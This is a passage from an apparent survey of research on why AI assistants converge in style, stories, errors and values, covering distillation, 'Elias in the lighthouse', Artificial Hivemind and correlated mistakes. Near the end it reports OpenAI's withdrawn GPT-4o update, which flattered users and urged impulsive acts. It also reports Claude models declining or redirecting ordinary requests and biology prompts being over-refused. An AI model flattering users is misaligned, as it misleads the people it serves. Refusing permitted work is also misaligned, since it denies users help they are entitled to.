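| Numbered lists | 83 | 77 | 76 | 75 |

The two students have the same base model, but one uses more than twice as much bold text as the other because its teacher does. Feuer and Hegde report an average ratio of 2.61 between the students, but this is inflated by one rare heading level that one student used 33 times and the other 3 times. Without it, the average is about 1.7. Skills transferred much less reliably. Across six benchmarks, the better teacher produced the better student only half the time, no better than chance.

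*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that students can amplify their teachers' biases, because synthetic text over-represents whatever a teacher does most often. Formatting shows little sign of this. Qwen's student used 9 percent more bold text than its teacher, and Llama's student used 18 percent less than its teacher. Social biases could still be amplified, since formatting counts don't measure them.

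Models also seem to pick up stances from their training data. Bhatia and colleagues found that models copied the positions in WildChat and Alpaca. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues between the stances in open models' training data and those the models expressed. Eight issues is a small sample, and the pretraining datasets it examined also had similar stances to one another, so the correlation alone can't show that the models' stances came from post-training.

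Developers also have little reason to use several teachers. Feuer and Hegde found that mixing teachers' answers did not improve benchmark scores, and they recommend choosing the best source. Developers who follow that advice and consult similar benchmarks may well pick the same teacher. Karouzos and colleagues, however, advise against learning from only one or two teachers if variety matters.

### Elias in the lighthouse

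Assistants share a habit of putting lighthouses in their stories, which is specific enough to look for in training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending five versions of "Write a story" 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and Olmo 3 7B Think. Just over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 56 percent of Claude's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

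To find the most typical words, Hamilton and Mimno had another model extract the characters' names, their jobs and the settings. They kept words that at least two of the four models used, then used a statistical method to find a small set of the most common ones. The 11 resulting words were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the jobs keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. Overall, 88.3 percent of the stories contained at least one of them. That figure is high partly because the researchers chose the words for being common in these stories.

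It also hides large differences between the models. The table shows how often each word appeared per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

All four models wrote about lighthouses far more often than novelists do, but they gave their characters different names. Gemini strongly favored Elias, GPT favored Mara, and Olmo favored Elara, while Claude rarely used any of the three.

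Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the words in 2,700 recent English novels and in Olmo 3's training data, which is the only public training data among the four. They used a classifier to pick out fiction, and about a quarter of what it labeled fiction in a test was something else. These are again rates per million words:

| Word | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data | Olmo's own stories |
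|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| Mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |

Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (just under 4 percent) contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 percent in the SFT data, 8.0 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. (The paper's counts for the three stages add up to 3,010, a small inconsistency.) Hamilton and Mimno infer that a small number of examples, combined with powerful training methods, had a disproportionate effect. They suspect that post-training steers models toward harmless tales like these and away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories. They leave that question for future work.

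### How far the tracing goes

The data explain Olmo's names fairly well. Elara is the most common of the three names in the post-training stories, followed by Elias and then Mara, and Olmo's stories have the same order. The data explain Olmo's lighthouses less well, because "mayor" is almost three times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training stories, but Olmo uses "lighthouse" seven times as often as "mayor".

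A share of 4 percent also can't by itself explain why these stories dominate, because a model that copied the frequencies in its data would use one of the words in about one story in 25. Preference optimization could account for the difference. By the formula given earlier, training multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(reward advantage / β). Going from 3 to 88 percent of stories multiplies the odds by about 244, and with β at 0.1 a reward advantage of 0.55 is enough.

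The paper doesn't establish that such an advantage existed. For preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected answers, the pairs wouldn't train a model to favor them. The reinforcement learning figure is even harder to interpret. A model doesn't copy example answers at that stage, so any story in the data must be part of a prompt or a reference answer.

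A simpler possible explanation is that lighthouses are common in the training stories that answer requests without details, even if they are rare in the data as a whole. Most people who ask a chatbot for fiction give details, such as characters from a favorite cartoon, but the test prompts gave none. Suppose that only 100 of the 78,958 stories answer a request without details, and that 50 of those feature a lighthouse. SFT alone would then teach the model to include a lighthouse in half the stories it writes for such requests. Hamilton and Mimno report the share by stage and source but not by type of prompt.

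They also didn't test Olmo 3's base model or its intermediate versions, which are public. Sending "Write a story" to each version would show when the lighthouses start appearing. Retraining without the 3,053 stories would show whether those stories are the cause.

The claim about the other three models is weaker. Hamilton and Mimno call it "likely" that all current models used the same preference data, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish theirs. Many open projects are known to share UltraFeedback, but it supplied only 341 of Olmo's stories, and about 47 of those contained one of the words. If the four models had learned their names from the same stories, they would probably favor the same name.

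### The names that other models favor

Mozo Quesada and colleagues reduced the repetition of names by asking models for sets of names with probabilities. They also recorded which names each model chose without this method. They tested 20 variants of ten models, and each variant wrote about 200 stories in four languages around a set of five pictograms. The table shows the two most common names for eight of the ten models when they received the pictograms as text.

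| Developer | Model | Most common names (number of characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75), Elara (26) |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68), Elara (42) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74), Leo (24) |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Elara (27), Lila (11) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Leo (23), Elara (18) |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30), Liora (16) |
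| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Nano | Mira (19), Mara (9) |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 20B | Léo (13), Mira (11) |

Gemini favored the name Elias under quite different prompts, and it was the model's top name in all four languages. OpenAI's two models have Mira and Mara among their top three names, which suggests that models from the same developer share some naming patterns.

Elara was among the top three names in six of the ten models, from four developers, and it was Olmo's favorite too. The name is almost absent from the novels that Hamilton and Mimno checked, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The common source could be a shared dataset, an older chatbot whose answers several developers used for training, or chatbot stories that had already spread across the web. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the lighthouse study as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents,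 a stronger claim than Hamilton and Mimno make.

When the researchers told each model to avoid its 20 most common names, other names became common instead. The new names included Hemlock for Gemma, Veyra for Ministral and Zog for Qwen 3.6, although Zephyr also came up often in several families. A shared source might explain why so many models default to Elara, but each model's tendency to repeat the same name, whatever that name is, seems to be a separate problem.

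### What reuse does to comparisons between models

Post-training can make models more alike when they share training data. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that gave different models the same training. Training on WildChat led both the Llama and Qwen models in Bhatia and colleagues' study to give many neutral answers on immigration. In Maiya and colleagues' study, a shared teacher made the three companies' assistants much more similar. The cross-tuning experiments found that the base model still affected cognitive biases and word probabilities, but users notice these less than tone or opinions.

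Reuse can also mislead researchers who compare released models. For example, the same Llama base became far more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat than after training on Alpaca. If every developer had used WildChat, released models would not show this gap. Researchers would find that any remaining differences followed the base model, and might conclude that post-training has little effect on stances, even though it had set the stance of every model they compared.

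Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of attributing similarities to web pretraining data when they come from a shared teacher model. Two open assistants with different base models can both write bulleted, confident answers because both were trained on GPT-4's answers, so they are not independent evidence that pretraining produces this style. For open models, researchers can check where the post-training answers came from, as Hamilton and Mimno could for Olmo but not for the other three models.

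## Similarity in what deployed assistants write and get wrong

Even without access to the training data, researchers can send many assistants the same prompts. They compare the assistants' responses to open-ended requests and their mistakes on questions with a right answer.

### A hundred open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied real requests with no single right answer. They used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 short English messages from WildChat that people had sent to GPT-4, and it labelled 26,070 as allowing several good answers. These form Infinity-Chat, which includes requests for a joke about electric vehicles and for a smartwatch feature for older people.

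The main test used 100 of the requests, each checked by three people. At least two of the three judged 89 of the requests open-ended. But in about a fifth of the ratings, the person thought the request had fewer than three reasonable answers, so similar responses to some requests would not be surprising.

Jiang and colleagues sent the 100 requests to more than 70 open and commercial models and discuss 25 of them in detail. They sampled 50 responses to each request from each model at a temperature of 1.0, then calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings of the responses.

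When one model answered the same request several times, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus wrote the same motto for a social media page, though that is less surprising because Alibaba makes both.

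Jiang and colleagues worry more about similarity between models than about repetition within one, but their scores show that a model's responses are more similar to each other than to another model's. They report within-model similarity in bands, whose midpoints average about 0.86. That is about 0.04 to 0.15 higher than the similarity between two different models, depending on the pair. In a related test, rewording a request lowered the average similarity of responses by 0.04, so for the most similar pairs, switching models seems to change the responses about as little as rewording the request.

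Another of their tests also gave a result between the extremes. The 25 models wrote 1,250 responses to each request, and the researchers counted how many models had written the 50 most similar ones. The average was about eight. If each model wrote unlike all the others, one model would have written all 50. Schaeffer and colleagues later calculated the opposite extreme. If all the models wrote the same way, each would have about a 13 percent chance (0.96^50) of being missing from the 50, so about 22 of the 25 would appear. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but neither extreme is an estimate for 25 writers who differ as much as people do.

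### Time as a river

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 responses in two dimensions and reported two clusters, one for time as a river and one for time as a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on responses from 43 open-weight models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, and on new responses from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. They had Claude Fable 5 record what each response compared time to. A response with several metaphors counts in more than one row.

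| Time compared to | 43 open-weight models (2,150 responses) | 15 commercial models (750 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |

Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no second cluster. The open-weight models produced 144 different comparisons, or 78 excluding one model that answered with long lists. The map was misleading because two dimensions can't capture much of the variation in embeddings. In the new responses, they captured 25 to 41 percent, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

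The time example also overstates how similar the models are in general. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models for metaphors on 12 topics, and the metaphors about time varied the least within each model and the third least across all the models pooled together.

This corrects the description more than the main claim. If nine in ten responses from 43 models use the same metaphor, those models are very alike on this request. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that, but they question whether it is a fault of the models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating the most common human answer. Nobody has collected human responses to the Infinity-Chat requests, so we don't know whether the models' responses are less varied than people's.

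Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited in Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), gave creative tasks to both models and people. They found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

Assistants might also converge on some requests and not others because people have a strong default answer for only some of them. According to the typicality formula, preference training makes models more alike when their base models already share the same most likely answer. Base models plausibly share a river as their most likely metaphor for time, but people have no obvious default for a random number or a story character's name. On those requests, models often differed in their most common answers, such as 42 and 73 for the number, or Elias and Mara for the name. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the base models' most likely answers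 on each kind of request.

### Different ideas with similar scores

The second dispute is about what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, but responses to the same request score far higher than that even when they express different ideas. To find out how often pairs with different ideas pass 0.8, Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having an AI label each response.

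| Pairs of responses to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different ideas, by AI labels | 54% | 20% |

The original pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so there is still some real repetition, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

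The first row comes from the test of repetition within each model, so the table provides little evidence about similarity between models. The nearest comparison for that is between the original averages (0.71 to 0.82) and the median for pairs with different ideas (0.70 to 0.72). The most similar pairs of models are clearly above that median, but the least similar are barely above it. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different numbers of requests and models.

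In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues softened three of the statements that Schaeffer and colleagues had criticized. They now describe two visually prominent regions on the map, say that random pairs are not a matched baseline, and present changes to training as only part of the remedy.

### Training or prompting

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p, a method of choosing tokens that is meant to increase variety. Because 61 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8, they originally concluded that developers need to change how they train models. The table's first row shows the figures from this test.

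Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, doesn't show that training is the solution, and that Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change to training. They also cite an earlier paper by Schaeffer and others, which reanalyzed the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected and found no gain in variety. If min-p doesn't add variety, its failure here isn't informative.

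Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, and all five raised measured diversity on most combinations of topic and measure. One told the model to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the responses that the AI could classify fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent. The researchers did not assess the quality of the metaphors.

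It is less clear that prompting makes models differ more from each other. Instructing the 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the diversity between them by 26 percent on one measure, but did not increase the average distance between their typical responses. Each model may have become less predictable without becoming more different from the others.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at a possible cause of this similarity in training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs, then compared these with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores matched human opinion less well on responses that people rated about equally or disagreed about. If several developers used the same reward model, its arbitrary preferences could push their assistants toward the same answers.

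The evidence for this is limited. A correlation usually falls when researchers keep only items of similar quality, because there is less variation left to predict, so the drop might have occurred even if the reward models were equally reliable on every response. The researchers also did not train any assistants on these scores.

### The same wrong answers

Mistakes are easier to interpret than metaphors because people can agree on what counts as a mistake. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm.

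| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect of both models being more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

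The random figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. The effects come from a regression, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. "More accurate than average" means one standard deviation above the leaderboard average. Models of similar size also agreed more often.

Most of the agreement doesn't depend on having the same developer. On Helm, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, and sharing a developer added only about two points. Later studies found an even smaller developer effect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that the judges' errors were about as correlated between companies as within them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates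 and found that errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than between families.

A few pairs of models on Helm agree so closely that a common origin seems plausible. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. Two products with different names may not be independent, and an outsider can't always tell.

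Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead measures how often the remaining models in the study pick the same wrong answer to each question. Suppose 70 percent of wrong answers to a question go to one misleading option and 15 percent to each of two others. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong will agree about 54 percent of the time (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²), compared with 33 percent if they picked among the three wrong options at random. Part of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found must come from options like this. Such options might also mislead people, but they did not compare the models' wrong answers with people's.

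Mistakes in the answer key could help explain why more accurate models agree more. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be marked wrong and appear to share an error. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. Those 30 are a small share of the errors for a model marked wrong on 400 questions, but half for one marked wrong on 60. Agreement on "errors" would then rise with accuracy even if the models were no more alike. In the test of small models on numerical estimates, 5.5 percent of the answers in the key were flagged as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5 percent, so a bad key was not the main cause there.

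### When asking a second assistant doesn't help

Whatever its cause, the overlap makes it less useful to ask a second model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

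Asking one assistant the same question repeatedly doesn't necessarily expose these mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each usually kept giving it when asked again. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

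Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. That 20 percent includes both applicants the models wrongly ranked low and weak applicants who should do badly with every employer.

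### Forecasts that miss together

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, extended the comparison to predictions. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that had already been settled. The error on each question is

error = forecast probability − outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. Gemini's had a correlation of 0.75 with GPT-4o's and 0.74 with Claude's.

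The models could have learned some outcomes in training, because the questions were settled as early as 2019. Spiro therefore removed the 27 percent of questions that all three had answered correctly with great confidence. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. He contrasts this with a 2014 study's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three assistants amount to "a single oracle with noise".

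The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both errors are measured against the same outcome, so both forecasters are badly wrong whenever something unlikely happens. Suppose that 40 percent of questions end in yes, and that two forecasters who know nothing about the individual questions each independently give numbers around 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the outcomes and 0.01 for each forecaster's numbers, so the correlation between their errors is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.01), or 0.96. Comparing the models with individual people on the same 568 questions would show whether 0.77 is unusual, but Spiro takes his human range from other research.

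The study of numerical estimates avoids much of this problem. Its researchers still found a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 between models after removing the part of each error that follows from the size of the true answer. In Spiro's study, the better evidence of a shared fault is that all three assistants overestimated the chance of a yes, by an average of 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini.

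### Two stages in every product

None of these studies can show which stage of training made the assistants similar, because finished products differ in both pretraining and post-training. Spiro lists three possible causes that his data can't separate: overlapping web text, human feedback that rewards the same habits, and similar architectures. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the effect of sharing a developer could come from either stage, because models from one developer usually share both pretraining data and post-training methods. Models with the same architecture may also have different base models, since unrelated developers can use the same design.

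When Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, the models picked up its style but not its knowledge. Shared factual mistakes therefore probably come more from pretraining, whereas shared formatting and stock phrases can easily come from post-training. One of Spiro's results suggests that human text is a source of bias. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors across five subject areas followed a pattern similar to the models', with a correlation of 0.87. But that correlation is based on only five points and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

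Pretraining and post-training could both be necessary for assistants to share metaphors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two base models each compare time to a river in 40 percent of their responses and use many different images in the rest. If we took one response from each model, both would use the river about 16 percent of the time. If post-training then raised each model's share to 90 percent, both would use it 81 percent of the time. The models would have learned the metaphor in pretraining, and post-training would have made them sound alike by making them use it more often.

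Jiang and colleagues plan to run their test on base models and measure the effects of different kinds of post-training. Open models such as Olmo 3 already make part of this possible.

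## Differences in values and manner among deployed assistants

Assistants that use the same metaphors and make the same mistakes can still differ in what they treat as a good answer. Researchers compare their priorities by giving them requests in which two values conflict, and compare their manner by having an AI judge review their answers to ordinary requests.

### Requests that force a choice

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, 2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations with users. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values. For each pair, they had Anthropic and OpenAI models write a user request in which serving one value would mean neglecting the other. The models then rewrote each request twice, making the user strongly favor one value and then the other. In one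 request, someone due to address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. About 300,000 of the requests were distinct enough to draw different responses.

Twelve models answered them: five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). It then placed all twelve responses on both scales. This gives

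disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value's twelve scores.

Zhang and colleagues count disagreement as high when the standard deviation reaches 1.5, as it does if six models score 1 on a value and six score 4. If eleven models give the same score and one differs, the standard deviation reaches 1.5 only if the eleven are at one end of the scale and the other model is at the opposite end. A high standard deviation therefore usually means that the responses are spread out.

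At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. On about a quarter of the requests, no two models disagreed significantly. The first figure can be high even if each pair rarely disagrees, because twelve models form 66 pairs. If each pair disagreed on only 2 percent of requests, independently of the others, at least one pair would disagree on 74 percent of them. Disagreements tend to cluster, so the true rate per pair is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the first figure alone.

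The requests also overstate how much the assistants differ in everyday use. Most conversations don't force a choice between two values, and in about two-thirds of these requests the user pushes hard for one side.

### What each developer's models favor

Zhang and colleagues took 43,960 requests on which the models disagreed strongly and had Claude 4 Opus name the values that each response expressed more distinctively than the other responses did. They sorted these values into 26 categories and counted how often each model expressed values from each category.

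| Developer | Values its models expressed more often |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI | Efficiency and resource optimization, professional and technical excellence |
| Google and xAI | Emotional depth, critical thinking |

Models from the same company generally had similar value profiles, but there were exceptions. Some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others, with no clear pattern by developer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that companies pay less attention to such values when they train a model's character.

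Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often stood apart from the rest, for different reasons. When an undecided voter asked which US presidential candidate to choose, Grok 4 named Kamala Harris and GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden. Claude models more often stood out for caution. Claude 4 Opus, 4 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet declined to write a letter in the voice of a user's dead father. When asked for a simple sorting function, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Opus offered to teach the user to write it.

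The method exaggerates these contrasts because it uses only the requests on which models disagreed most, and then picks out what is distinctive in each response. The judge is an Anthropic model that scored its own responses as well as other models', using values drawn from Claude's conversations. The scoring prompt labeled every response with the name of the model that wrote it, so the judge may have relied partly on what it had learned about these models in training.

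Some differences may come from safety systems that run alongside the models rather than from the models themselves. Claude 4 Opus refused biology requests, including one for a plan to study synthetic biology, much more often than other requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a safety classifier that Anthropic runs with the model.

Models from the same company can also disagree. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 requests with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models and 20,790 among the five Claude models. OpenAI trains all its models to follow the same Model Spec, but the spec leaves room for interpretation. When three AI judges checked responses against it, any two agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the judges disagreed about whether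 a response that complied was factual.

Zhang and colleagues say that the patterns by developer could come from pretraining data, post-training data or the companies' written principles. Their experiment can't separate these possible causes.

### How the question changes the answer

A model's apparent values also depend on whether it may decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, and then had it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each test produced a ranking of the 16 values, and they compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

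ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a value's two positions and n is the number of values. If a model ranks four values 1, 2, 3, 4 when asked directly and 2, 1, 4, 3 when it acts, every d is 1 and ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

When models had to choose every time, the correlation between their answers to direct questions and their choices in dilemmas varied widely, and it was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions, Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. When they could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 percent of the direct questions, so forcing them to choose had hidden a lot of indifference.

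Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave so many neutral answers that few choices remained to rank. The fall to zero therefore doesn't show that models act against their stated values.

Forced choices can also make two similar models look opposed. Suppose one model has a 51 percent probability of putting privacy ahead of creativity and another has a 49 percent probability. Mahajan and colleagues had every model give its most likely answer, so these two would contradict each other every time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models wrote free responses and could compromise or hedge, which avoids part of this problem.

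### Manner in ordinary conversation

Findeis and colleagues compared three families of assistants on 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For each of 40 traits, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether a model's response or GPT-4o's showed more of the trait. The table gives each trait's strength, from −1 to 1, in the newest model they tested from each family. A positive value means the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o did.

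| Trait, relative to GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Chat | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.58 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| More bold and italics | −0.43 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| More confident statements | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| More casual language | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 0.16 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| More empathetic | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| More ethical considerations | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
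| Refuses to answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The models differed most in length and formatting. They hardly differed in how often they refused or raised ethical considerations, which seems to contradict the value study. But Findeis and colleagues had filtered out offensive prompts, and ordinary requests rarely give a model a reason to refuse. Assistants may therefore differ in manner all the time, but in values only when a request brings those values into conflict.

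The choice of judge affects scores for tone more than scores for formatting. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro's strength for politeness fell from 0.47 to −0.22, and GPT-5.1-Chat's strength for casual language rose from 0.03 to 0.63. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strength for bold text was 0.71 with both judges. Findeis and colleagues found that the judges agreed on whether a trait was stronger, weaker or not clearly different in 68 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the family.

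### Whether versions differ as much as products

Findeis and colleagues also measured how much each family changed over about a year. For each trait, they took the largest gap between any two versions in the family, then averaged these gaps over the 40 traits. The last two rows of the table show the same measure for models from different companies, calculated from the scores Findeis and colleagues published.

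| Models compared | Average largest gap |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5.1-Chat, GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.26 |
| Claude: Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.13 |
| Gemini: 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-Chat, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.22 |

Versions of ChatGPT differed from one another slightly more than the three companies' products did. Versions of Claude and Gemini differed only about 60 percent as much as the products. ChatGPT also changed the fastest, since its three versions came out closer together than those of the other families. GPT-5-Chat used far more bold text than GPT-4o (0.69), and GPT-5.1-Chat used far less (−0.50).

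ChatGPT's shift toward short, plain answers went against raters' usual preferences. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2024, people slightly favored structured formatting (0.17) and longer answers (0.16). In another preference dataset, both expert and non-expert raters favored longer answers, and a GPT-4 judge favored them slightly more strongly. If developers followed only such ratings, their assistants would all give longer, more heavily formatted answers, but OpenAI moved the other way with GPT-5.1-Chat.

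The companies' models also became more alike on some traits. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users on their questions much more than GPT-4o did (0.55), and GPT-5-Chat somewhat more (0.20). The newest model from each family was within 0.03 of GPT-4o.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

These figures don't show what the developers changed between versions. OpenAI has explained a good deal about one update. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and on April 28 it began to restore the previous one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

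OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, each with new post-training. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

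Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. User approval had contributed to the model's sycophancy, and it also helped hide the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

The update is close to a natural experiment, because people used both versions in the same product within days of each other. It still leaves the cause uncertain:

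- OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and added "fresher data", which could mean more training on recent text.
- Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI did not publish a test that removed them one at a time.
- OpenAI implies that the base model stayed the same but doesn't say so.

The company also reduced much of the harm before the full rollback by changing only the system prompt. Although the cause is uncertain, the episode is good evidence that a company can unintentionally make an assistant much more sycophantic in post-training. Huang and Cai found that open models' general tendency to give way was mostly set before post-training, but none of those models was trained with a reward known to favor agreement.

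### A habit traced to one reward

OpenAI found a more specific cause for its models' growing habit, starting with GPT-5.1, of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1's launch, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", which was instructed in its system prompt to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as other responses.

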